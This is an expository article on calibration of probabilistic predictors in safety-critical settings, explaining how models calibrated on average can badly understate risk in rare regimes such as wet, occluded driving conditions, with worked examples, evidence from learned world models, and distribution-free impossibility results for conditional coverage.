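# Marginal calibration, conditional calibration and multicalibration in safety-relevant regimes

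## What does it mean for a predictive model to be calibrated?

A forecaster or model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the frequencies with which the events occur. For a calibrated weather service, rain falls on 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain, on 80 percent of the days given an 80 percent chance, and so on for every probability it uses. Meteorologists worked with the idea first, and *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gave it the form that machine learning later adopted. Checking calibration takes a long record of forecasts, because a single dry day is compatible with a 30 percent chance of rain.

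Calibration matters for safety wherever somebody relies on a model's probability of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes certifying AI systems with three components. A world model predicts what happens next, given a state of the world and an action. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee therefore depends on the world model's accuracy. If the world model gives a one-in-a-million chance of collision to a manoeuvre that actually causes a collision one time in a hundred, a valid proof can certify a dangerous car. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets the specification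 over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that is about 37 percent. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by proposing that a world model include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is unreliable. This works only to the extent that the uncertainty is well calibrated. In Britain, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has £59 million for this line of work and now centres on an open-source toolkit for AI agents that write formally verified artifacts.

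### A yes/no event

Let X be a case drawn at random, described by everything known before the outcome: speed, weather, the planned action. Let Y be the outcome, 1 if harm follows and 0 if it does not. A predictor is a function f that gives each case x a probability f(x). All cases that receive the same value v form a level set, and f is calibrated when the outcome occurs with frequency v in the level set of v:

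E[Y | f(X) = v] = v, for every value v that f takes.

E stands for the average, and the bar reads "among cases where".

Suppose a world model for a self-driving car predicts the probability of a near miss at each of 1,000 junctions, giving 0.1 for 700 of them and 0.4 for the other 300. If the model is calibrated, we should expect 70 near misses in the first group and 120 in the second. Suppose the long-run average counts are instead 49 and 141. The total is still 190, so the model is right on average across all the junctions, but it overestimates the risk in the first group and underestimates it in the second.

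Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such gaps into one number, weighting each level set by its share of cases:

ECE = Σ_v P(f(X) = v) · |E[Y | f(X) = v] − v|.

In this example, the average gap between prediction and true frequency is 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.042. If the true frequencies are known, we can fix the predictor by simply replacing 0.1 with 0.07 and 0.4 with 0.47. In the draft textbook *Uncertain*, Roth proves that this replacement always yields a perfectly calibrated predictor and lowers the mean squared error by exactly the average squared gap, which is 0.0021 here.

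ECE is hard to estimate from data because a modern model rarely outputs the same number twice. Analysts therefore group nearby predictions into bins and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. Opposite errors within a bin can then cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. For example, if a bin holds equal numbers of cases predicted at 0.05 and at 0.15, and harm occurs in 10 percent of each group, the binned gap is zero even though every prediction is off by 0.05. According to *V-ECE* (2026), the binned estimate is also biased, usually upwards, and does not converge to the true value as data accumulate.

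Even the exact ECE can change sharply when the predictions barely change. A predictor that gives 0.5 to every toss of a fair coin has an ECE of zero. If it instead gives 0.501 to the tosses that land heads and 0.499 to those that land tails, the ECE rises to 0.499, though each prediction has moved by only 0.001. Partly for this reason, *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses smooth calibration error. This is the largest value of E[ψ(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))] over weighting functions ψ that stay between −1 and 1 and change only gradually with the prediction, so a small change in the predictions changes the error only a little.

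When harms are rare, a low ECE can be misleading. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that where a model is nearly always correct, a degenerate predictor with uniformly high confidence can have a deceptively low ECE. Similarly, a predictor that gives every case zero probability of harm has an ECE of only 0.001 if harm follows in one case in a thousand.

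### Calibrated and uninformative

A predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the base rate, the overall share of cases in which the event occurs, is perfectly calibrated. Its only level set contains every case, and the event occurs at the base rate within that set, so E[Y | f(X) = v] = v holds exactly and the ECE is zero. Dawid made the same observation about a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day. Because such a forecast is the same in every case, it doesn't help anyone decide whether to cross a particular junction at a given moment.

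It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher risks to the cases in which the event will happen. A model can have either property without the other. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, validated on two million patients. NICE Framingham scored slightly higher than QRISK2-2011 on the usual measure of discrimination (0.776 against 0.771, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary treatment threshold of 20 percent, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206, nearly twice as many.

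Gopalan and colleagues restate a classic theorem of Foster and Vohra in terms of proper losses, which are penalties that a forecaster minimises by stating the true probability. A predictor is calibrated if and only if no rule for re-mapping its outputs (such as reading every 0.1 as 0.07) lowers the expected loss under any proper loss. A decision maker who sees only the predictions can therefore take them at face value. The theorem gives no such assurance to someone who also sees that the road is wet, because it compares the predictor only with re-mappings of its own outputs.

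### Forecasts that are distributions

Many world models output a whole distribution for a quantity such as a position or a temperature. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) gives the example of a robot near a cliff. An estimate of 1.5 metres for the robot's position is dangerous without a spread, because a planner has to keep a wider margin when the spread is large. The simplest check on the spread is coverage, the probability that a prediction interval contains the outcome. If the model is calibrated in this sense, its 95 percent intervals contain 95 percent of outcomes and its 50 percent intervals contain half.

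The probability integral transform (PIT) checks all levels at once. If F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function, then F(y) is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than y. The PIT value is F(Y), where Y is the actual outcome. For example, if the forecast was a normal distribution with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and the temperature reached 22, the PIT value is 0.84. When Y is drawn from F and F is continuous, the probability that F(Y) is at most u equals the probability that Y is at most F⁻¹(u), which is u. PIT values from correct forecasts are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cluster near 0 and 1 when forecasts are too narrow, and near the middle when forecasts are too wide.

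A central 90 percent interval contains the outcome exactly when the PIT value lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so coverage can be calculated from the distribution of PIT values. But central intervals can have the right coverage at every level even when the forecasts are biased. For example, every outcome could lie above the forecast median. This bias can be seen in the PIT values but not in the coverage.

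A forecaster can produce a flat PIT histogram without issuing the correct distributions. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 rounds in which nature draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution and then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues the correct distribution. A climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the overall distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, which is equivalent to a base-rate forecast. An unfocused forecaster blends the correct distribution with a copy shifted by one unit up or down. A fourth forecaster, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, picks at random among three faulty forecasts: half a unit too high, half a unit too low, or too wide. All four histograms were essentially flat. Hamill's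 forecaster never issues the correct distribution, yet the cumulative distribution of its PIT values departs from uniform by at most 0.0032. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that one should look for the sharpest forecasts, meaning the most concentrated, among those that are calibrated.

Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, explain that for yes/no outcomes, a uniform PIT, with a random draw to smooth out the two steps, is equivalent to the definition by level sets. For quantities they set a stricter standard, auto-calibration, which requires that among all cases that received the same forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The ideal and climatological forecasters meet this standard, but the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster do not.

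### From average correctness to the true probability

For a yes/no event, the possible demands on a predictor form a ladder, from weakest to strongest:

- Average correctness: E[f(X)] = E[Y].
- Calibration: E[Y | f(X) = v] = v for every v.
- Calibration within regimes: E[Y | f(X) = v, X in S] = v for every v and every regime S on a chosen list.
- The true probability everywhere: f(x) = E[Y | X = x] for every x.

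A regime is a set of cases picked out by features known before the outcome, such as a wet road with a blocked view. The list of regimes is the audit class, and multicalibration requires the model to be calibrated in each of them. If the audit class includes the set of all cases, each condition in the list implies those above it. No condition implies the one below it. The junction model with 49 and 141 near misses is correct on average but miscalibrated. With the calibrated counts of 70 and 120, it can still fail multicalibration. The 700 quiet crossings may consist of 600 in clear conditions, with 30 near misses, and 100 on wet roads with a blocked view, with 40 near misses. The model states a 10 percent risk for all 700, but the near-miss rate is 5 percent in the first regime and 40 percent in the second.

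Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar hierarchy for clinical models, with mean, weak, moderate and strong calibration. Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to equal the true probability for every combination of predictor values. They call this utopic, and no method can guarantee it from data without further assumptions. The hierarchy has no step for regimes between moderate calibration, which concerns groups of patients with the same predicted risk, and strong calibration, which concerns single patients.

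The levels of calibration can also be seen as tests of whether an observer can distinguish a predictor's model of the world from reality. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) compares the real world with a hypothetical one in which the predictor's probabilities are true. A predictor is calibrated if an observer who sees only predictions and outcomes cannot tell the two worlds apart. If the observer also sees which regimes a case belongs to, the predictor must be calibrated within those regimes to pass. If the observer sees all of x, the predictor passes only if it gives the true probability for each x.

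Dawid had already extended calibration beyond level sets in 1982. His theorem concerns a forecaster who issues daily probabilities from one coherent probability distribution. Anyone may choose a test set of days, using any rule that relies only on information available before each day's outcome. As the test set grows, the average forecast and the observed frequency converge with probability one. Without the restriction on information, someone could select only the dry days and make any rain forecaster look miscalibrated. The probability in the theorem is the forecaster's own, so the theorem shows that a coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated, but it is not evidence of actual performance. Dawid found this embarrassing for the theory of coherence, because no realistic forecaster is that sure of being calibrated.

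In one of his examples, a forecaster treats days as independent and forecasts rain at roughly the frequency observed so far. The forecasts settle at the long-run rate and are calibrated. But if wet weather tends to persist, it will rain more often than forecast on days that follow rain, and a test set of only those days will reveal the error.

Dawid also doubted that the strongest condition, matching the "true" probability in each case, means much. Defining the true probability of rain for one day would require a set of days identical to it in all relevant respects, and forecasters might not agree on which days those are. In practice, E[Y | X = x] depends on what x records, so adding a sensor can change the "true" probability even when the road stays the same.

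### "Marginal" and "conditional"

The terminology for calibration is muddled. In *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) say they tried for some time to list every notion of calibration and gave up.

"Marginal" always refers to an average, but what is averaged over varies. Roth averages over all inputs, and his marginal guarantee for means requires only that predictions be correct on average, so calibration is already a stronger condition. In conformal prediction, a family of methods that puts prediction sets around the output of any model, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define marginal coverage as a probability of at least 1 − α that the set contains the outcome of a new test point. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains that this probability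 averages over both the new point and the calibration data used to set the size of the set. An engineer with an unlucky calibration sample may therefore get 90 percent intervals that cover fewer than 90 percent of future cases, even though the guarantee holds.

Gneiting and colleagues use "marginal calibration" differently, to mean that the average of the forecast distributions equals the overall distribution of outcomes. One of their example forecasters is marginally calibrated in this sense even though it always gets the sign of the mean wrong, like a weather forecaster who predicts warmth for every cold spell and cold for every warm one. For a yes/no event, the condition requires only that the average forecast probability equal the overall frequency of the event.

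"Conditional" can mean conditional on the prediction or on the features. Gneiting and Resin condition only on the forecast, following Dawid's principle that one should judge forecasters on their forecasts and the outcomes alone. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025), and in the conformal literature generally, conditional coverage means the right coverage at each value of the features. Valentin reserves "conditional calibration" for a forecast that equals the true distribution at every point, and says this cannot be tested from a finite sample.

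From here on, marginal calibration means that E[Y | f(X) = v] = v when all cases are pooled. Conditional calibration means that the same equation holds within a stated regime, and full conditional calibration means that f(x) is the true probability at every x.

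## How can a model be calibrated on average and wrong where harm occurs?

A level set usually mixes cases with very different risks. Calibration constrains only the average of those risks, so a model can overestimate the risk in some regimes, underestimate it in others and still be calibrated. The law of total expectation makes this exact. Suppose the regimes S₁, S₂, … divide up all cases without overlapping. The frequency of harm in the level set of v is then an average of the frequencies in the regimes, weighted by each regime's share of the level set:

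E[Y | f(X) = v] = Σ_i P(X in S_i | f(X) = v) · E[Y | f(X) = v, X in S_i].

If f is calibrated, the left side equals v. The shares add up to 1, so subtracting v from both sides gives

Σ_i P(X in S_i | f(X) = v) · (E[Y | f(X) = v, X in S_i] − v) = 0.

Each bracket is the model's error in one regime, positive where the model understates the risk. Only the weighted sum of these errors has to be zero, so a small overestimate in a common regime can offset a large underestimate in a rare one.

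### A driving example

Suppose a driving model predicts the probability that a manoeuvre ends in a crash. The road may be wet or dry, and the view may be clear or occluded (blocked). The last column gives the crashes expected if the forecast for every manoeuvre is the base rate, 0.0245.

| Regime | Share of manoeuvres | True crash probability | Crashes per 10,000 manoeuvres | Crashes forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
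| Dry, clear | 0.70 | 0.01 | 70 | 171.5 |
| Wet, clear | 0.15 | 0.03 | 45 | 36.75 |
| Dry, occluded | 0.10 | 0.03 | 30 | 24.5 |
| Wet, occluded | 0.05 | 0.20 | 100 | 12.25 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.0245 | 245 | 245 |

The constant forecast has an ECE of zero. It predicts 101.5 crashes too many on dry roads with a clear view and 101.5 too few in the other three regimes combined. Almost all of that shortfall is in the wet-occluded regime, where the true risk is about eight times the forecast. That regime contains 5 percent of the manoeuvres and 41 percent of the crashes.

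If a verifier approves every manoeuvre with a predicted crash risk below 5 percent, it will approve all 10,000. With the true probabilities it would reject the 500 wet-occluded manoeuvres, which lead to 100 crashes. The harm grows if a planner relying on the model chooses such manoeuvres more often than the drivers in the data did.

More informative models can have the same fault. A model that detects water but not occlusion can predict 0.0125 on dry roads and 0.0725 on wet ones. It is again calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but the true risk in the wet-occluded regime is 2.8 times the prediction. With a 10 percent limit, the verifier still approves every wet-occluded manoeuvre. With a 5 percent limit, it rejects them but also rejects the 1,500 wet manoeuvres with a clear view, whose risk is only 3 percent.

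### How large can a hidden error be?

Let p(x) be the true probability of harm in case x, and let ε be the model's average absolute error, E|f(X) − p(X)|. The cases inside a regime S contribute only part of this average, so

P(S) · E[|f(X) − p(X)| given X in S] ≤ ε.

Dividing by P(S) shows that the average error within S can be as large as ε/P(S), and it reaches that size when the model is right everywhere else. For example, a model that is right in the other three regimes but predicts zero risk for wet-occluded manoeuvres has an average error of 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or one percentage point, but misses 41 percent of the crashes.

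We can use the same inequality to find how small a model's average error must be to guarantee a small error in a rare regime. To guarantee that the error in S is at most δ without looking at S separately, we need ε to be at most δ · P(S). If S contains one case in a thousand and δ is one percentage point, the average error has to be at most 0.00001.

ECE gives even less protection, because errors of opposite sign cancel before the absolute value is taken. The constant forecast has an average absolute error of 0.0203 and an ECE of zero. For a calibrated model, the only limit comes from the fact that frequencies cannot be negative. Harm in S cannot exceed all the harm in the level set, so

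E[Y | f(X) = v, X in S] ≤ v / P(X in S | f(X) = v).

A calibrated forecast can thus understate a regime's risk by a factor of up to one divided by the regime's share of the level set. For the constant forecast in the wet-occluded regime, that limit is 20, and the true risk would be 49 percent if every crash happened there. If the regime held only one manoeuvre in a thousand, every one of them could end in a crash and the forecast would still be calibrated.

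### Errors in spread can cancel too

The same cancellation can occur when each forecast is a full probability distribution. Valentin describes models that are overconfident when their predicted uncertainty is low and underconfident when it is high, and calls this the worst failure mode for safety. The prediction intervals can have correct coverage overall but be too narrow when predicted uncertainty is low.

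Gneiting and colleagues give an example in which the errors cancel exactly. In a simple version, the outcome always comes from a standard normal distribution. Half the time the model issues a forecast F that is too wide, an equal mixture of normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2. The other half, it issues the same forecast shrunk to half the width, which is too narrow. If F puts probability p below a point q, the narrow forecast puts probability p below q/2. The outcome falls below these two points with probabilities Φ(q) and Φ(q/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The average of these probabilities is F(q), which equals p by definition, so the PIT histogram is exactly flat.

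This model's 90 percent intervals contain 90 percent of outcomes overall, but 99 percent when the forecast is wide and only 81 percent when it is narrow. Outcomes fall outside the narrow intervals about twice as often as they should, which is close to the maximum possible when half of all forecasts are narrow. If only one forecast in twenty were narrow, 99 percent intervals could miss 20 percent of outcomes in those cases and still have the right coverage overall. Grouping the forecasts by their predicted variance would reveal the problem.

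Meteorologists encountered this problem in ensemble forecasting, where a weather centre runs a model many times from slightly different starting points. They rank the observed value among the ensemble members and plot how often each rank occurs. A reliable ensemble produces a flat rank histogram, the counterpart of a flat PIT histogram. Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) showed that unreliable ensembles can produce one too. The Hamill forecaster that Gneiting and colleagues simulated mixes two off-centre forecasts with an over-wide one. The 90 percent intervals contain only 86 percent of outcomes for the off-centre forecasts and 97 percent for the over-wide one, but the mixture's coverage in the simulation was 89.5 percent.

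Hamill also found that a U-shaped histogram, which forecasters usually read as a sign that the ensemble is too narrow, can result from a bias that varies with conditions. The histogram for each variable can also be flat while the ensemble gets the relationship between locations wrong. Such an ensemble might forecast the level of each of two rivers reliably and still misjudge the chance that they flood together.

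In *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, Dirkson and Buehner (2025) report that forecasting centres still rely heavily on checking whether an ensemble's rank histogram is flat and whether its average spread matches its average error. They studied ensembles whose members vary too little or too much over the whole record. For normally distributed variables, such an ensemble can pass both checks. But when its members vary too little and the forecast is for unusual weather, the truth falls consistently among the most extreme members.

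Suppose the day's weather signal μ comes from a standard normal distribution, and the temperature, on a standardised scale, is normal with mean μ and variance 1. A forecaster halves every signal and issues a normal forecast with mean μ/2 and variance 1.25. Over all days, the temperature minus the forecast mean also has variance 1.25, so the PIT histogram is flat. But on a day with μ = 2, the forecast is centred on 1, and the temperature exceeds the forecast's 95th percentile 20 percent of the time, four times as often as someone using that percentile to prepare for heatwaves would expect. Dirkson and Buehner add that tuning the ensemble's spread to satisfy the usual checks can make the forecasts worse.

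Reliability can also vary by location within one forecasting system. In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues examined 19 years of two-day temperature and wind forecasts from a ten-member ensemble at 90 weather stations in the United States. Reliability differed widely between stations. At some, the forecasts were biased or had the wrong variance, and at others the forecasts and observations followed completely different distributions. A histogram pooled over all the stations would not separate these faults.

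### Why training produces these errors

Training minimises average loss, so each regime counts in proportion to its share of the data. With squared error, an error of size d throughout a regime S adds P(S) · d² to the expected loss, the same amount as an error of d · √P(S) in every case. The constant forecast is wrong by 17.55 percentage points in the wet-occluded regime, which adds as much to the loss as an error of 3.9 points everywhere, so correcting it would noticeably reduce the loss. If the regime held only one case in 2,000, the same error would add as much as an error of 0.4 points everywhere, and a slight improvement on ordinary roads could reduce the loss as much as correcting it.

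Rare regimes also have few training examples. A training set of 10,000 manoeuvres would contain about five from a regime that makes up one case in 2,000. If the true crash risk in that regime is 20 percent, there is a 33 percent chance that none of the five ends in a crash. A model that fits such small groups closely will mostly fit noise. Methods that prevent this, such as penalties on complexity, pull the predictions for rare cases towards those for similar common cases. This usually improves average accuracy, but it lowers the predicted risk for a rare regime that is much more dangerous than the common cases it resembles.

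Smoothing across the boundary between regimes can cause the same error even with unlimited data. For example, a model that adds one fixed amount of risk for a wet road and another for an occluded view cannot represent how much more dangerous the combination is than the two separate effects suggest. The least-squares fit predicts crash probabilities of 0.4 percent for dry-clear, 5.6 for wet-clear, 6.9 for dry-occluded and 12.1 for wet-occluded. It is right on average over all wet manoeuvres and over all occluded ones, yet it understates the wet-occluded risk by 8 percentage points. Recalibration would fix this small model because each regime has its own predicted value. In a model with hundreds of features, many different kinds of case can share a predicted value, and recalibration would correct only their average. More flexible models can represent a sudden jump in risk, but they need examples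 on both sides of it to learn where it lies.

Finally, the inputs may lack the feature that separates the regimes. *Towards Safe World Models*, a review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists incomplete data and partial observability among the causes of unsafe predictions. A feature can also be present in the raw observations but lost when a world model compresses them into an internal state, as many do. Two situations may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe, and training a model only to predict reward does little to preserve that difference. Wang and colleagues also note that models built around objects and spatial layout may miss rare objects and occlusion. Without the feature, the best possible prediction is an average over the regimes, like the 0.0725 for every wet road.

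### Evidence from learned world models

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2026), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested the effect of a missing feature. A robot arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate, with the bottle either empty or filled with rice. They trained two world models on 650 recorded motions, half of them with an empty bottle. One model used only camera images, which do not show whether the bottle is full until rice comes out. The other also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger. In 50 trials with a filled bottle, the robot then ran a controller trained to spill, and they recorded the spill probability each model gave to the short action sequence that caused the spill. The camera-only model gave more than half of these sequences a probability below 20 percent, while the model with touch did so for only one.

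This error occurs within a regime, filled bottles, that the camera cannot identify. The missing feature may not explain the whole error, however. If half the bottles are empty and a certain tilt always spills from a full one, a calibrated camera-only model should predict 50 percent for that tilt. Predictions below 20 percent suggest a further error, unless similar-looking motions in the training data usually ended without a spill. The count also covers only sequences that ended in a spill, and even a perfect forecaster gives low probabilities to some events that happen. The contrast with the touch model is therefore stronger evidence than the count alone. The experiment also does not establish that the camera-only model was calibrated on average, because Kim and colleagues did not compare its predicted probabilities with spill frequencies over all motions.

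Their accuracy figures do show how an average can hide a difference between models. Both models predicted whether a 16-step motion would be safe. Their predictions on held-out data were scored with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The camera-only model scored 0.988 and the model with touch 0.991. On the samples where the two disagreed, the camera-only model scored 0.000 and the model with touch 0.738. The reported error rates imply that they disagreed on only about 1 percent of samples, so these cases barely affected the overall scores.

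Without touch data, the robot could be made safer only by making it more cautious with every bottle. Kim and colleagues set each model's alarm threshold so that only about 12 percent of spill-causing motions would go ahead. The threshold was 2 percent predicted risk for the camera-only model and 24 percent for the model with touch. In new trials, both systems spilled from 14 percent of the filled bottles, but the camera-only system allowed the pouring motion with only 18 percent of the empty bottles, compared with 60 percent for the system with touch.

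*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six leading video world models reproduce known distributions of outcomes. The nine scenes included a die, a roulette wheel, a person reaching a T-junction and a Galton board, in which a ball falls through rows of pegs into one of several bins. Each model generated 32 videos from the opening image of each scene. A vision-language model recorded the outcomes and agreed with human annotators on 152 of 162 videos. Ten of the 54 combinations of model and scene had too few usable videos to test. Of the other 44, 28 departed significantly from the true distribution after correction for the number of tests.

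The models usually produced a few outcomes far too often. Google's Veo 3.1 generated the same roll in all 32 dice videos. In videos from Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0, a ball went left and right equally often at a symmetric fork, but the same ball came out in every usable lottery video. Sadeghi and colleagues traced part of the problem to guidance, a setting that pushes generated videos closer to the prompt. In the one model where they could change it, weaker guidance gave more varied outcomes but fewer usable videos.

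These failures are miscalibration for a given input, which each test reveals by holding the opening image and prompt fixed and examining the whole distribution of outcomes. Pooling results from different images could hide it. Veo 3.1 also made the person turn the same way in all 32 T-junction videos. If the person always turned the other way in a mirror image of the scene, the pooled results would show an even split. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that developers who use such models to stress-test self-driving cars or robots could miss rare dangers, because the simulated futures vary too little. However, their benchmark can detect only large errors. The green pocket on a European roulette wheel should come up less than once in 32 spins on average, so 32 videos reveal little about whether a model gives outcomes that rare the right probability.

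## Why can calibration at every single state not be guaranteed from data?

Calibration at every single state would prevent errors from cancelling between regimes, but data cannot guarantee it when features are continuous, because no exact state occurs twice. A car that records its speed, the distance to the next vehicle and the brightness of the road will never meet the same combination of readings again. The training data therefore contain no examples at a new state x, only examples nearby, and the risk at x could differ sharply from the risk around it. However large the training set, it is equally consistent with a risk that jumps at x and one that doesn't.

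Statisticians have proved theorems to this effect, mostly for prediction intervals. Let C(x) be the set of outcomes that a method predicts in state x after training on n examples. The method has full conditional coverage if

P(Y in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every x,

where α is the permitted rate of misses and "almost every" allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. The guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every distribution the examples might come from.

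### The unseen spike

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, showed that such a guarantee is worthless in practice. Their results concern non-atoms, which are states that have probability zero of recurring exactly. In Vovk's version, if a method has distribution-free coverage of 1 − α at almost every state, then at almost every non-atom it must return a set of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α, so the average length is also infinite. If the outcome is one of a fixed list of labels, each label must appear in the set with probability at least 1 − α, so a 95 percent method with 100 possible labels returns at least 95 of them on average.

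Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Let P be the real distribution and y any outcome, however absurd. A second distribution usually draws cases from P but, with a tiny probability ε, produces exactly the case (x, y). Under this second distribution, x has positive probability and y always follows it, so the method must include y in C(x) with probability at least 1 − α. But a training set of n examples contains the added case with probability at most nε. With 10,000 examples and ε at one in a billion, that is one in 100,000. The training data are therefore almost the same under both distributions, and under P the method must include y with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, that probability must be at least 1 − α. Since y was arbitrary, the same holds for every outcome.

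A method can achieve 1 − α coverage at every state without looking at any data, by returning all possible outcomes with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the theorem also rules out a method that guarantees this coverage while giving narrow intervals where the distribution is smooth and wide ones where it is not, because the theorem's conclusion holds for every distribution without atoms, including the smoothest.

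The same argument works for a probability of harm, which is what a verifier needs. Suppose a method gives an upper limit on the true probability of harm at x, and the limit is guaranteed to be correct with 95 percent confidence at almost every x, whatever the distribution. If we plant a harmful case at x, the true probability there becomes 1, so the limit has to be 1 at least 95 percent of the time. Removing the planted case barely changes the training data, so the limit must be 1 just as often when x is perfectly safe. Lei and Wasserman cite a related older result that no useful distribution-free confidence band exists for the average outcome as a function of x, which for a yes/no event is the true probability.

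### Ignoring small sets of states

A spike with a probability of one in a billion may hardly matter, so perhaps the requirement is simply too strict. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, tested a weaker one. They chose a tolerance δ and required coverage only on sets of states with at least that much probability:

P(Y in C(X) | X in S) ≥ 1 − α, for every set S with P(S) ≥ δ.

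With δ = 1 this is marginal coverage, and as δ shrinks towards zero it becomes full conditional coverage.

A crude way to satisfy this requirement is to use a method with marginal coverage of 1 − αδ. As with the average error in the previous section, the miss rate in S is at most the overall miss rate divided by P(S). This bound is αδ/P(S), which is at most α because P(S) is at least δ.

The table shows the required sample sizes and interval widths for α = 0.05. The third column gives the smallest number of held-out examples that split conformal prediction needs to produce a finite interval. This method sets the interval's width by ranking past errors. The last two columns give interval widths for two kinds of noise around a known mean: normal with standard deviation 1, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails.

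| Smallest protected set (δ) | Marginal coverage needed | Examples needed | Width, normal noise | Width, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 19 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 199 | 5.6 | 14.9 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 19,999 | 8.1 | 71 |

The main theorem of Barber and colleagues is that essentially nothing shorter works. Let L(q) be the shortest average length with which someone who knew the distribution could cover a share q of outcomes. Any method that meets the weaker requirement then satisfies, for every distribution without atoms,

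average length of C(X) ≥ the minimum over c between 0 and 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαδ).

The number c accounts for methods that sometimes return the empty set and compensate with wider sets at other times. For both kinds of noise in the table, the minimum is at c = 1, so the widths shown are the shortest possible.

Ignoring small sets does not help, because a set of states need not be a recognisable regime. It can be any scatter of points, including the states where something extreme happened to occur. The proof starts with a huge list of cases drawn from P and marks the 10 percent with the most extreme outcomes. No two cases share a state, so the states of the marked cases form a set S that contains none of the others. If cases were instead drawn at random from this list, S would have a probability of 10 percent, so the method would have to cover 95 percent of the outcomes in S, all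 of which are extreme. With 10,000 training examples and a list of a trillion cases, the chance of drawing the same case twice is below one in 10,000, and without a repeat the data look exactly like data from P. The method must therefore also cover 95 percent of the most extreme tenth of outcomes in the real world, so its misses in that tenth can amount to only about 0.5 percent of all outcomes.

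### How rich can the family of regimes be?

The proof fails if S must come from a limited family, because the family may contain no set that picks out exactly the marked states. Barber and colleagues therefore also studied coverage over a chosen family, which corresponds to the audit class in multicalibration.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the richness of a family of regimes. A family shatters a group of points if, for every way of selecting some of them, it has a member that contains the selected points and none of the others. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the family shatters. For example, the regimes "speed above v", for every v, have VC dimension 1, because they can include or exclude any single case but cannot include the slower of two cases without the faster. With d features, the family of all balls and the family of all half-spaces (the regions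 on one side of a flat boundary) each have VC dimension d + 1. Shattering m points takes 2^m different sets, so a list of 1,000 regimes has VC dimension at most 9.

Barber and colleagues prove a result at each end of the scale:

- If the family shatters almost every group of 2n + 2 points, limiting the sets has gained nothing, and the lower bound on interval length is the same as for all sets. Half-spaces over 20,001 continuous features reach this threshold when there are 10,000 examples.
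- If the VC dimension is well below δn/log² n, a variant of conformal prediction gives intervals nearly as short as those that someone who knew the distribution would draw by the same rule around the same fitted model.

The negative result applies to methods, such as conformal methods, whose guarantee covers all exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information. For methods whose guarantee covers only independent draws, Barber and colleagues could prove the result only when the dimension is far above n². Whether it holds for these methods between the two thresholds is an open question.

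The positive threshold depends heavily on how rare the regimes are, because δn is the expected number of examples in the smallest protected regime. With a million examples, δn/log² n is about 524 for δ = 0.1 but only about 5 for δ = 0.001, before multiplying by a constant the theorem doesn't specify.

### Assumptions that restore the guarantee

The impossibility does not apply to atoms, which are exact states with positive probability. As Vovk notes, a method can calibrate on such a state alone and ignore all other examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this gives coverage at every state when the number of states is finite. Digital sensors have finitely many possible readings, but this helps little in practice. Twenty yes/no features define 1,048,576 states, and each needs at least 19 examples for a finite 95 percent interval. That requires almost 20 million examples, even if they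 are spread evenly. The planted-case argument also applies to rare states with positive probability. If a state has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 examples will include it with a probability of at most 1 percent, so a 95 percent method must include each possible outcome there with a probability of at least 94 percent.

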